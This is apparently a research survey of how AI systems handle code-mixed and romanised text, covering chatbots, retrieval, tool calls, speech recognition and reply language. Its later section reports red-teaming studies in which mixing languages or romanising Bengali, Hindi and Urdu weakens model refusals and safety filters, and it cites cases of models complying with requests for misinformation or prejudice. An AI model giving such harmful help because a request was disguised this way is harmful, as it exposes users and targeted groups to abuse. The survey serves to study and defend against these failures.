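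Since 94% of the messages were neutral, a program that labelled everything neutral would have a weighted F1 score of about 91 but would never alert the facilitator to a negative message. Only 24 of the 137 negative messages were entirely in English. About 2% of the English messages were negative, compared with nearly 11% of the Swahili ones. Of the seven models tested, all now old, Mistral 7B had the best overall score, but GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were better at finding the negative messages. A facilitator who chose by overall score would therefore have picked a model that was worse at the task the groups needed. The weaker models tended to rely on the English words in a mixed message, so they made mistakes when the complaint was in Swahili or Sheng.

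In Nepal, most people who tried a chatbot for questions about sexual and reproductive health typed Nepali in Latin letters. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) collected about 14,000 questions in supervised sessions between October 2023 and February 2024 and had health experts check the answers. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, and only 35.1% of its answers were accurate, complete and free of other problems.

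When the team put 100 of the questions to GPT-4, the share of accurate answers rose from 26% to 50%. Of the 21 clearly inaccurate answers, 17 were romanised replies to romanised questions. GPT-4 did better when it answered a romanised question in Devanagari, which again suggests that it had understood the question. The study doesn't give the total number of romanised replies, so readers can't calculate their error rate.

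Some of the Nepali users switched to English after a poor reply. This makes the failure harder to find, because the log then contains an English question with a good answer, and the operator may conclude that people prefer English. The same switching may have happened at MomConnect, where 56% of women registered in English but 76.5% of the sampled questions were in English. Users who don't know enough English to switch may stop writing instead.

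*Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) describes a more encouraging case from Pakistan. The researchers ran workshops with 30 women at a public college in Lahore, all of whom avoided Urdu script in their everyday messages. They typed Urdu in Latin letters instead, often adding English words. The team then built a WhatsApp chatbot about menstrual health, based on GPT-4o and answers from a gynaecologist, and 13 women sent it 403 messages over two weeks. The researchers and a doctor read the logs and found no harmful or clinically inaccurate replies.

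The narrow subject and an expert's answers probably helped prevent errors. But even if the readers caught every error, finding none in 403 messages is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.7%, which would mean a lot of bad advice in a national service. At least six of the 13 women shared a phone with their mother or sister. For them, a request to send more details about an intimate problem could have worse consequences than a short delay.

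A separate maternal health chatbot in India has moved from testing to a pilot. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, built a triage step that combines fixed rules with software that matches messages to descriptions of symptoms. High-risk messages get a reply written by experts, while GPT-4 Turbo answers the rest using medical guidelines. In a test with 150 labelled messages, the triage step caught 86.7% of emergencies. Users' questions are short and often mix languages, so the triage step could be weaker on one written form without the overall figure showing it, just as the overall recall in *Script Gap* did not show the difference between Punjabi and Marathi.

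Evidence of this kind is thinner for some very large groups. *Batayan* (2025), a set of language tests for Filipino, describes Taglish, the mixture of Tagalog and English, as arguably the Philippines' real common language, but doesn't test how well a deployed service handles messages from Taglish speakers. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026) asked people about Arabizi, Arabic typed in Latin letters. Many objected to it, and some called it unnecessary now that Arabic keyboards are everywhere. But five participants typed Arabic only this way, and others pointed out that some Arabs who grew up abroad can't read Arabic script, so they couldn't use a service that required them to write in it.

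## Retrieval, tool calls, speech and the language of the reply

Tests such as *Script Gap* give a language model the user's own words. In a deployed system, a model that handles mixed-language messages well can still fail the user if search, speech recognition or a tool call goes wrong.

### Searching with a mixed query

Older search engines match words. The standard formula, BM25, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rarer words more weight. If a customer of an English help centre types "refund kab milega" ("when will I get the refund"), only "refund" can match, so any page about refunds is a candidate and nothing favours the one that explains how long refunds take.

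Newer systems use an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector meant to represent its meaning. The software computes a vector $d$ for every page in advance. When a query arrives, it computes the query's vector $q$ and ranks the pages by the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert d \rVert}$$

If the embedding model handles Hindi well, "refund kab milega" and its English translation ("when will I get the refund") get similar vectors and find the same page. If it doesn't, the vector mostly reflects "refund", and a page about who qualifies for a refund may outrank the one about waiting times. Systems pass only the top few results to the language model. The Indian eye hospital's chatbot passes three passages, so one that slips from first place to fourth never reaches the model.

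Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, measured the loss by rewriting English search queries by hand as mixtures of English with Chinese or Japanese. The documents stayed in English. Their main score, nDCG@10, gives more credit the closer relevant documents are to the top of the first ten results:

$$\mathrm{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

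$r_i$ is the relevance of the result in place $i$, and $Z$ is the sum for the best possible ordering. If only one page is relevant, the score is 1 when that page comes first, 0.43 when it comes fourth and 0 when it misses the top ten. The table gives scores out of 100 for the Chinese mixtures on two of the tests, one about arguments on controversial questions and one about COVID-19 research.

| Retriever | Arguments, English | Arguments, mixed | COVID-19, English | COVID-19, mixed |
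|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 60.3 | 37.7 | 55.6 | 46.4 |
| e5-large-v2 (mainly English) | 42.5 | 22.9 | 66.6 | 50.4 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 49.3 | 42.8 | 71.6 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 75.8 | 68.6 | 94.7 | 89.7 |

The best retriever lost 5 to 7 points, and the mainly English one lost 16 to 20. Multilingual training helped a lot on the arguments test but hardly at all on the COVID-19 test, where both e5 models lost about 15 points. Each test has only about 50 queries, so small differences between retrievers may be due to chance.

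Like CodeMixQA, these tests have no version entirely in the other language, so they can't isolate the effect of mixing. But they show what a perfect translation step could recover, because such a step would produce the English query.

An experiment with the mainly English retriever suggests that unknown words cause much of its trouble. Zeng and colleagues added Chinese words to its vocabulary and built each word's starting vector from those of its English translations. The score on the arguments test rose from 22.9 to 38.6, close to the English score of 42.5. The same change for Japanese raised the score only from 22.9 to 27.0, so vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

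Zeng and colleagues also built a larger benchmark of 11 tasks, using a language model to write the mixed text, and they report drops of up to 27%. One task, reordering a list of similar questions from a technical forum, has a large influence on the averages. On this task, a small Qwen3 retriever's score fell from 63 to about 36 or 37 in all four language mixtures in the main results, while its scores on ordinary retrieval fell by only 4 to 7 points. The task accounts for about half of the model's overall loss in the Japanese mixture. Such a large and uniform fall may come from the task's set-up rather than from the languages.

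None of these queries is romanised. Romanised Hindi would probably do worse, because BM25 treats spelling variants such as "kab" and "kb" as different words, and they may be split into fragments that were rare in an embedding model's training data, but this is an inference rather than a measured result.

### Acting on a mixed request

Suppose the customer writes "Kal 2,500 ka payment fail ho gaya" ("My payment of 2,500 failed yesterday"), and the system has a tool that looks up payments by date and amount. The model has to recognise that it needs a tool, choose the right one, fill in every required field, and write each value in a format the tool accepts. The date is harder to fill in than the amount because "kal" can mean "yesterday" or "tomorrow", and only the past tense of the verb shows which is meant.

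If a model copies "kal" into the date field, the tool rejects the call, and software can detect the error and ask the customer for the date. If the model fills in tomorrow's date, the call is valid but finds nothing, and the system may tell the customer that no such payment exists. A wrong amount could bring up somebody else's transaction. Errors are more serious when the tool issues refunds or cancels orders, because the system may carry out the wrong action before anyone notices.

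*Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam et al., 2026) studied the copying error. The researchers translated single requests from a standard English benchmark for tool calls into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, and left the tools in English. Across 13 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, fully translated requests caused many more failed calls than English ones. When calls failed in Chinese and Hindi, the models had usually understood the request and chosen the right tool, but had copied words from the request into fields that accept only English. In Igbo, which has far less training data, copying was less common and the models misunderstood the request more often.

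Luo and colleagues also made a mixed version, which kept the values in English (for example, "New York") and translated the rest. Several models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, made fewer errors on it than on the full translation, and in some cases no more than on the English original. Mixing seems to help when the values the tool needs are already in English, much as it did with factual questions. It does not help with "kal", where the value is in Hindi.

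The benchmark counts a call as failed unless its values exactly match the expected text. A model given "a large bed" in a translated request gets no credit unless it outputs "queen-sized bed". Failure rates may therefore be higher than in a real system that accepts several wordings.

Some tools need the opposite convention. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, a study from Amazon, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) expect values to be in the user's language unless the tool specifies otherwise. In their example, a customer orders food in Spanish, and the model picks the right tool but fills in the details in English, so the order fails. An operator with both kinds of tool can't solve the problem by telling the model to write all values in English.

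*PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) tested a simpler decision on mixed text, choosing a department for a support message. Its 156 messages mix English with Hindi, Spanish or Arabic, all in Latin letters, and the options are billing, technical and other. An English model chose correctly for 85% of the messages and a multilingual model from the same family for 79%, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.134$). On messages written entirely in one of 12 other languages, in its usual script, the English model scored 61% and the multilingual one 77%. Sending every message that contains Hindi to a multilingual model may therefore not help when the Hindi is romanised.

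After extra training, the English model reached 96% on the mixed messages. The task is easy, since a single word such as "refund" is often enough to identify the department. A language model also wrote and labelled all the messages, so real customers' messages may well be harder to route.

The evidence on tool calls from mixed-language requests is limited. Luo and colleagues' mixed requests are partial translations, and Chauhan and colleagues translated whole requests. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) varies the language of the request and of the tool descriptions separately but doesn't mix languages within a request. No benchmark yet seems to use tool requests that bilingual people wrote naturally, with their own ways of giving dates and amounts.

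### Hearing a switch of language

The standard measure of speech recognition is word error rate. Software aligns the recogniser's transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the recogniser substituted ($S$), deleted ($D$) or inserted ($I$):

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a caller says "refund kab milega", and the recogniser writes "refund cub milega", because "kab" sounds much like the English word "cub". That is one error in three words, or 33%, and it removes the word "when" from the question. The measure gives every word the same weight, so an error in an unimportant word would count just as much. It can also count errors that aren't there. If the recogniser writes "payment" in Devanagari and the correct transcript has it in Latin letters, a simple comparison counts a substitution, although the recogniser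 heard the word correctly.

Speech recognisers choose between similar-sounding words partly by how likely each is to follow the words before it. An English word is less likely after several Hindi words, so a recogniser may output a similar-sounding Hindi word instead. Setting the recogniser to one language for the whole recording makes this worse, and automatic language detection doesn't help much if it returns only one language. Recognisers have also been trained on little mixed speech. Sheth and colleagues cite an estimate that mixing raises the error rates of monolingual recognisers by 30 to 50%, but recent tests of current systems are better evidence.

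*AfriSwitch*, the collection of African speech from August 2026, contains recordings of natural conversation in 16 languages and varieties mixed with English. The best of five recognisers had an average word error rate of 35.9%, and none got below 24% on any language. Training aimed at African languages predicted performance better than a model's size or the number of languages it nominally covers.

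Error rates are much lower in some other languages. *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial recognisers on English mixed with Egyptian Arabic, Saudi Arabic, Persian and German, using 300 samples of each mix. The best, ElevenLabs Scribe v2, had a word error rate of 13.2%. An operator in Nigeria shouldn't expect to match that figure just by buying the same product.

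The African error rates are far above published rates for the same languages without mixing, but the published rates came from cleaner, more carefully prepared recordings, so background noise and casual speech could account for part of the gap. *MUSCAT* (2026), a set of multilingual scientific conversations, allows a closer comparison because the switched words come from the same recordings as the rest. Every recogniser tested did significantly worse on the English words that speakers inserted than on the speech in general. Some samples are tiny, with 17 switched words in the Turkish speech and 54 in the German. The English words may also have been harder to recognise if many were technical terms.

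An overall error rate can hide how poorly a speech recogniser handles one of the languages in mixed speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested 11 recognition set-ups on speech that mixed English and Yoruba, with English as the main language. Two systems tied at an overall error rate of 66.2%, but one, Kimi-Audio, made fewer errors around the points where speakers switched languages. The systems' rankings by overall error rate correlated strongly with their rankings on English words (0.74) but hardly at all with their rankings on Yoruba words (−0.10). Eleven set-ups are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but a company that picked a recogniser by its overall score would have learned little about how well it recognises Yoruba.

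Speech recognition errors are hard to catch later because they look like clean text. When a person types "kb" for "kab", the spelling is visibly irregular, and a language model may take this into account. A recogniser that mishears "kab" may write "cub", which is correctly spelt, and it usually passes on no record of how uncertain the transcription is. The language model can sometimes guess from context that a word is wrong. But a wrong number or date often makes sense in the sentence, and then the model has no basis for correcting it.

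### Which language to answer in

People who mix languages rarely say which language they want the reply in. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 335 Korean-English conversations with chatbots and found that users named a reply language in only 45, often because they wanted a translation. In the rest, the chatbot had to infer the language.

To test this, Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o insert Korean nouns into English questions and English nouns into Korean ones. One example is "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?", where the Korean means "warm-up set" and "exercise". Six native speakers, three of each language, chose the language they would expect the answer in, and the researchers kept only the questions that at least two agreed on. The expected language was the matrix language, so this question should get an answer in English. Software labelled the language of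 each sentence in a model's reply, and the reply passed if most of its sentences were in the expected language. An English answer could still pass with a few leftover Korean terms.

The five models passed 61 to 86% of these questions. Nearly all the failures were on questions in English with Korean nouns, which the models often answered in Korean. When the question was in Korean with English nouns, they answered in Korean at least 97% of the time. Oh and colleagues found the same pattern with Chinese and Indonesian nouns. The table shows how often each model answered in English to questions with English grammar.

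| Model | Korean nouns | Chinese nouns | Indonesian nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.2% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 71.7% | 79.4% | 44.4% |
| Exaone 4 | 49.0% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 | 54.3% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

When the prompt named the language, all the models passed nearly every time, so they could write the answer in English but misjudged which language the user wanted. Their choice followed superficial features of the question. The more Korean characters it contained, the more often they answered in Korean, and they also tended to answer in the language of its last word. Script alone can't explain the pattern, because Indonesian uses Latin letters.

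Answering in Korean may be more reasonable than the models' scores suggest. Someone who uses Korean nouns in an English question probably knows Korean, and companies may have trained their models on data from people who were happy with a Korean answer. But the native speakers disagreed with this choice. For over 92% of the questions, they rated a reply in the wrong language as at least uncomfortable, meaning they would specify the language next time or reject the answer and ask again. The questions were synthetic, and the researchers had removed the most ambiguous ones, so real users may be more tolerant.

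A second test paired an instruction in one language with a text in the other, so the right language for the reply depended on the task. Someone who asks in Korean for an explanation of an English passage probably wants it in Korean, but someone who asks in Korean for corrections to an English email wants an English email. The models passed only 58 to 68% of these cases. Some replies in the right language still contained fragments of unrelated languages, such as Cyrillic letters in the middle of a Korean word.

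These results suggest that a model would probably reply in Hindi to the payment message, whose grammar is Hindi. They don't show which script the reply would use, and a customer who types in Latin letters may not want Devanagari. Explicitly requesting a script doesn't always work either. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Telugu script in many of the answers it was asked to romanise. Such failures are hard to measure because language detectors are unreliable on romanised text.

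Bilingual users generally seem to want a chatbot to follow their choice of language, even when it changes. In Bush and colleagues' study of 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, Papiamentu and Spanish made up 15% of messages in a conversation about university and 24% in one about food and culture, so a single language setting in a user's profile would often have been wrong. The students reported being no less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person, contrary to the researchers' prediction, though a study this small could have missed a modest difference.

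Replies in the wrong language also lead people to switch languages. One student wrote in English, "I eat it here and there", received a question in Dutch and carried on in Dutch. Another wrote two words of Dutch, got a reply mostly in Papiamentu, and answered in English that they hadn't understood the question. An operator could mistake these switches for a language preference, as with the Nepali users who switched to English after a poor reply.

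### How the errors combine

A caller who asks a bank about a failed payment depends on all of these steps. Suppose that the recogniser gets the important words right in 90% of mixed calls, the search finds the right page in 93%, the model fills in the tool's fields correctly in 95%, and the reply is in the right language in 95%. These rates are made up for illustration. If the steps fail independently of each other, the chance that all of them succeed is the product:

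$$0.90 \times 0.93 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.755$$

About one mixed-language call in four fails at some step, although no single step fails more than one time in ten. Suppose the same steps succeed in 97%, 98%, 98% and 99% of calls in English. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 92% for the whole call. Callers who mix languages would then experience a failure about three times as often (24.5% against 7.8%), even though the largest difference at any one step is seven points.

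The independence assumption probably doesn't hold. An unusual dialect may cause errors at every step, which would concentrate the failures in fewer calls. With these four rates, the share of calls without any failure could be as high as 90%, if every other failure happened in a call that the recogniser had already got wrong, or as low as 73%, if no call had more than one failure. Multiplying the rates also counts a call as failed even when a later step repairs the error, such as when the language model corrects "cub" to "kab".

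Errors can also make later steps harder. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a test of tool use with unreliable tools, found a gap of up to 15 percentage points for stronger models when tool calls depended on the results of earlier ones. The test didn't involve mixed language, but a date misheard at the start of a conversation could similarly affect a series of look-ups.

An operator can avoid the independence assumption by measuring each step only on the cases in which every earlier step succeeded. Chauhan and colleagues do this for tool calls, counting the language of the values only when the model has chosen the right tool and filled in every required field. Multiplying these success rates gives the exact share of cases that pass every step. The separate rates also show where failures begin, which a success rate for the whole task cannot do, as Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) point out in *ToolRobustBench*.

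## Refusals and safety filters

Most deployed systems have two layers of protection against harmful requests, and a change of written form can weaken both.

The first layer is the language model's training. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, and rely on it to refuse similar requests later. The second layer is a separate safety filter.

Models learn to refuse requests mostly from English examples, and safety filters are also trained mostly on English. A model may understand a harmful request in romanised Hindi well enough to answer it, but not refuse it as it would in English. Filters are often much smaller than the models they protect, so they may not understand a message that the model can. Filters that look for listed words also miss new spellings, just as they miss look-alike characters. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey of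 mixed-language modelling, attributes part of the problem to mixed text weakening these keyword filters.

A harmful request succeeds only if it gets past both layers:

$$P(\text{harmful help}) = P(\text{filter passes it}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{filter passes it})$$

Suppose a filter misses 30% of harmful requests and the model behind it would comply with 30% of them. If the two fail independently, 9% of harmful requests succeed, but if they fail on the same requests, 30% do.

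### Harmful replies in ten mixed languages

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) compared three small open models' replies to English questions with their replies to mixed versions of the same questions in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*. Each mixed version took its grammar and about 60% of its content from one of ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Spanish, and the rest of its content from English. A general set of 814 questions covered subjects such as extremism and political corruption, and a smaller set of about 300 covered sensitivities specific to one culture, such as caste. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was harmful or offensive.

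| Model | General, English | General, mixed | Culture-specific, English | Culture-specific, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 9.2% | 67.6% | 36.6% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 49.1% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 84.7% |

The rise is smaller for the culture-specific questions partly because Llama and Mistral already gave harmful replies to three quarters of them in English.

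GPT-4o was the only judge for the main results, and it may be less reliable on mixed text. Native speakers checked a sample of replies and disagreed with its judgments on 16.7% of those in Hindi and 20.0% of those in Bengali. Even if every disagreement was a harmless reply that GPT-4o had called harmful, phi-4B's harmful-reply rates on the general questions would fall only to about 57% in Hindi and 45% in Bengali, compared with 5% and 3% in English.

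Some of the published figures don't match. Phi-4B's average rises from 9.46% to 69.08% in the text, but from 9.19% to 67.58% in the table. An eleventh language missing from the table would explain the difference. The English rates in the table all fit 74 questions per language, and 814 is 11 × 74. If phi-4B had given 9 harmful replies to the 74 questions in that language, its English average would be 9.46%.

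The mixed rates are harder to account for, because almost none of them match a whole number of harmful replies out of 74. The Spanish rate for phi-4B, for example, is 73.11%, but 54 harmful replies would be 72.97% and 55 would be 74.32%. The study doesn't explain the mismatch. Perhaps the researchers left out some replies or used a different number of mixed questions. The discrepancies are much too small to account for a rise from 9% to 68%, but the decimals are not very reliable.

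The study also didn't test the questions entirely in Hindi or Arabic, so its results can't separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of using a language other than English. The figures here come from the 2025 version, before Banerjee and colleagues published the study in a machine-learning journal in 2026.

### Do harmful words lose their influence?

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing reduces the influence of the words that would normally trigger a refusal. They call this saliency drift. To measure it, they used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributed to a model's output, and ranked the tokens in each question. A word $w_i$ in question $x$ gets the inverse of its rank:

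$$RI(w_i; x) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_x(w_i)}$$

The drift is the difference between the word's score in the English question and the score of its counterpart $w'_i$ in the mixed question $x'$:

$$\Delta RI(w_i) = RI(w_i; x) - RI(w'_i; x')$$

If the most influential word in the English question falls to fourth place in the mixed one, its drift is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. One example invites prejudice against immigrants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the English word "destruction" had an influence of 0.92, while its Hindi counterpart, "nuksan", had 0.33. Mistral declined to answer the English version but repeated the prejudice in its reply to the mixed-language version.

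Words with harmful associations lost much of their influence in questions that got a safe reply in English but a harmful one in mixed language. They lost little when both replies were safe or both were harmful. We would expect this pattern if the loss of influence caused the harmful replies, but the evidence is mainly word clouds and selected examples. The loss could also be a by-product of whatever else caused the harmful replies.

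Inverse ranks exaggerate changes at the top of the list. A fall from first to second place counts as 0.5, while a fall from tenth to twentieth counts as 0.05. A tokeniser may also split a Hindi word and its influence across several pieces, so no single piece ranks high even if the word matters as much as before.

In a second experiment, Banerjee and colleagues translated only the most toxic words in each English question and asked for a mixed-language answer. Mistral gave harmful replies to 28% of the Bengali versions with one translated word and 18% of those with two, compared with 64% when the whole question was mixed. The Spanish rates were 51%, 39% and 76%. They conclude that the context around the toxic words matters more than the words themselves. The results are evidence against the simplest explanation, that a model fails just because it overlooks toxic words in another language,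 since translating those words alone should then have produced most of the effect. The experiment didn't test unaltered English questions with mixed-language answers, so it can't show whether translating the first word raised or lowered the rate of harmful replies.

### The same requests in three written forms

In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) ran a paired test on Bengali in October 2026. They collected 10,245 prompts from six existing sources and labelled them safe, offensive, harmful or severe. Offensive prompts are insulting or discriminatory but don't ask for harmful help. Harmful prompts ask for lower-risk harmful help, and severe prompts ask for high-risk harmful help. Each prompt has three versions, one in Bengali script, one in Latin letters, and one with about 40% of its words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu words.

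They asked six language models to label the 2,049 test prompts and ran three existing safety filters on the same prompts. The table gives the percentage of unsafe prompts that each model or filter passed as safe, where "unsafe" here covers all three unsafe labels.

| System | Bengali script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% |
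| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| TigerLLM (specialised in Bengali) | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% |
| *Average of the six models* | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |

Romanisation did far more damage than mixing. Mixing replaces some of the words and leaves most of the prompt in Bengali script, while romanisation changes every word. The number of inserted words made little difference, nor did whether they were English, Hindi or Urdu. Gemma 4 hardly changed, so a drop on romanised text isn't inevitable. None of the six models was among the strongest available in late 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

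The averages somewhat overstate the danger, because nearly a quarter of the unsafe prompts are merely offensive, and under the study's rules a model should normally answer those. But the six models also labelled 34.1% of the severe prompts in Bengali script as safe.

Models labeled between 9% and 31% of the prompts differently when only the written form changed. In all six models, changing to Latin letters made more correct labels wrong than wrong labels correct. The difference was statistically significant in a paired test for every model except Gemma 4.

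### Why fewer misses need not mean a better filter

PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and IndicGuard, built for Indian languages, missed about twice as many unsafe prompts when the prompts were written in Latin letters. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter, missed slightly fewer, but its false alarms affect how to interpret that result.

| Filter | Severe prompts caught, Bengali script | Severe prompts caught, romanised | Harmless prompts flagged, Bengali script | Harmless prompts flagged, romanised |
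|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 63.5% | 63.1% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 83.8% | 55.5% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 83.6% | 48.5% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

Llama Guard 3 seems to flag prompts more readily when they are romanised, whether or not they are unsafe. The share of unsafe prompts a filter flags minus the share of harmless prompts it flags is a rough measure of how well it tells them apart. When Bengali was written in Latin letters instead of Bengali script, this difference fell from 41.7 to 28.4 percentage points for Llama Guard 3, from 65.0 to 34.0 for PolyGuard, and from 59.1 to 32.4 for IndicGuard. Romanisation therefore made all three filters worse at distinguishing unsafe prompts from harmless ones.

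Switching from Bengali script to Latin letters affects PolyGuard and IndicGuard more on severe prompts than their overall rates suggest. PolyGuard missed 16% of severe prompts in Bengali script and 45% in Latin letters, while IndicGuard missed 16% and 52%. An operator who tested either filter only in Bengali script would expect it to miss about one severe request in six, but it could miss about half of romanised ones.

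### What happened behind the filters

Kabir and colleagues also gave the six models the unsafe prompts and calculated how often each filter would have stopped a harmful exchange. The table shows the share of harmful and severe prompts that the models complied with, averaged over all six. A blocked prompt counts as a refusal.

| Protection | Bengali script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 35.8% | 36.6% | 34.0% |
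| Model's own label used as a filter | 30.2% | 30.5% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.5% | 27.8% | 19.3% |
| PolyGuard | 19.6% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| IndicGuard | 16.5% | 16.6% | 22.6% |

Asking a model to screen its own input reduced compliance with harmful requests by only about five points. The choice of model mattered more. With no filter, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with fewer harmful requests in Bengali script and in mixed form than any of the other five models did when screening their own input.

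The two layers also failed on the same prompts more often than chance would predict. PolyGuard passed 31% of the harmful and severe prompts in Bengali script. If its misses had been unrelated to the models' behaviour, harmful compliance would have dropped from 35.8% to about 11%, but it dropped only to 19.6%. An operator who multiplied the two failure rates would therefore overestimate the protection. A likely reason for the overlap is that less obviously dangerous requests are harder both to flag and to refuse.

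The compliance rates are unreliable. Two language models judged whether each reply complied, and they agreed only 48.2% of the time, so a third model settled most cases. A judge might mark a reply as complying because it engaged with the subject, even if it gave no real help. In Bengali script, models handled 78% of the harmful and severe prompts appropriately but also complied with 35.8% of them. These add up to 114%, so at least 14% of the replies must have counted as both appropriate and compliant. The judges also graded how much each reply helped, and they rated between 5% and 22% of replies as giving material or direct help. That range is probably closer to the rate of what most people would call safety failures.

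The judges agreed more often, 81.9% of the time, on whether a reply was appropriate. Across all unsafe prompts, the average share of replies judged appropriate fell from 78.3% in Bengali script to 77.0% in mixed form and 68.0% in Latin letters. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, refused a request written in Bengali script for misinformation about a political candidate, but fulfilled the same request in Latin letters.

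### A classifier trained on all three forms

Kabir and colleagues then trained their own filter, also called BanglaShield, on all three forms of 7,172 prompts. It is based on MuRIL, an existing model of Indian languages, and has 237 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Gemma 4 31B. It mislabeled only 0.7% of unsafe prompts as safe in Bengali script, 1.0% in mixed form and 0.4% in Latin letters.

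They also trained versions on a single form. The scores are macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four labels.

| Training data | Tested on Bengali script | Tested on mixed | Tested on romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

The version of the filter trained only on Bengali script was almost as good as the full version on that script, but scored less than half as much on the same prompts in Latin letters. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a filter's performance doesn't automatically carry over to another script. MuRIL's original training included romanised text, but that was evidently not enough to prevent the drop. Training on mixed text improved results on native-script prompts, and vice versa, but neither helped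 much with romanised prompts.

The miss rates below 1% are much less likely to hold in a real service. The training and test prompts come from the same six sources, and fixed rules assigned the labels by source and category. Some sources contain no safe prompts, so the classifier could learn to recognise a prompt's source as well as its content. The general models had no such training, and their instructions listed the four labels without defining them, so BanglaShield's lead of more than 42 points over the best of them is hard to interpret.

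Most of the harmless examples are also unusually easy. Of the 698 in the test set, 576 are negative product reviews that a program turned into customer questions with templates. A typical one says that the writer is unhappy with a product's durability and asks how to get help from the seller. BanglaShield classified every one of these correctly in all three forms. Its published scores imply about 17 false alarms in Bengali script and 24 in Latin letters, all of which must be among the other 122 harmless prompts, which don't follow a template. The false-alarm rate on those 122 is roughly 14% in Bengali script and 20% in Latin letters.

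Software produced both the romanised and the mixed forms, and nobody checked them by hand. A single transliteration model probably spells more consistently than the public does. For the mixed prompts, the software replaced words without regard to grammar, and some of the published examples hardly make sense. Accuracy also varied by source. In Bengali script, the models chose the right label for 9% of the prompts from Bangladeshi court records and news reports, compared with 18% and 24% for the other two sources that contain only unsafe prompts. Romanisation hardly changed how appropriately the models answered the Bangladeshi prompts, which they already handled badly.

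Few tests use people's own mixed-language writing. In *Going PLACES* (2026), participants wrote mixed-language prompts for image generators, and the researchers compared them with machine translations into English. ShieldGemma, Google's filter, labeled over 90% of the prompts safe in both forms and another 2.13% unsafe in English but safe in mixed form. Since it labeled fewer than 10% of the English versions unsafe, that 2.13% is more than a fifth of the prompts it flagged in English.

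### When the model does not understand the request

Average harmful compliance in the Bengali test stayed near 35% in every written form, while filters and labels got much worse. This may be because a model can't do much to fulfil a harmful request it doesn't understand.

The average combines two opposite changes. When prompts were written in Latin letters instead of Bengali script, average harmful compliance rose from 35.8% to 41.1% in Gemma 4, Llama 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but fell from 35.9% to 19.9% in Command A+ and TigerLLM. These two models' rates of appropriate answers to offensive prompts also fell, from 71% and 76% to 25% and 33%, so they probably failed to understand the romanised text rather than recognising danger.

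An operator could lose this accidental protection by switching to a model that reads romanised Bengali better, though better models may also be better at refusing. In *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, Jamil and Rafi (2026) tested requests in English, in romanised Urdu and in a mixture of the two. Models with instruction training or reasoning ability were more robust. Jamil and Rafi take this as a sign that the failures come from gaps in safety training rather than an inherent limit of language models.

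Speech tests suggest that when models stop refusing harmful requests, some of their replies are confused and others comply. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) used synthetic speech to put 100 harmful requests to nine models that accept audio. The requests were in English, French, German, Italian or Spanish, or in a mixture of two of these languages.

| Spoken request | Refused | Off-topic reply | Complied |
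|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English and another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

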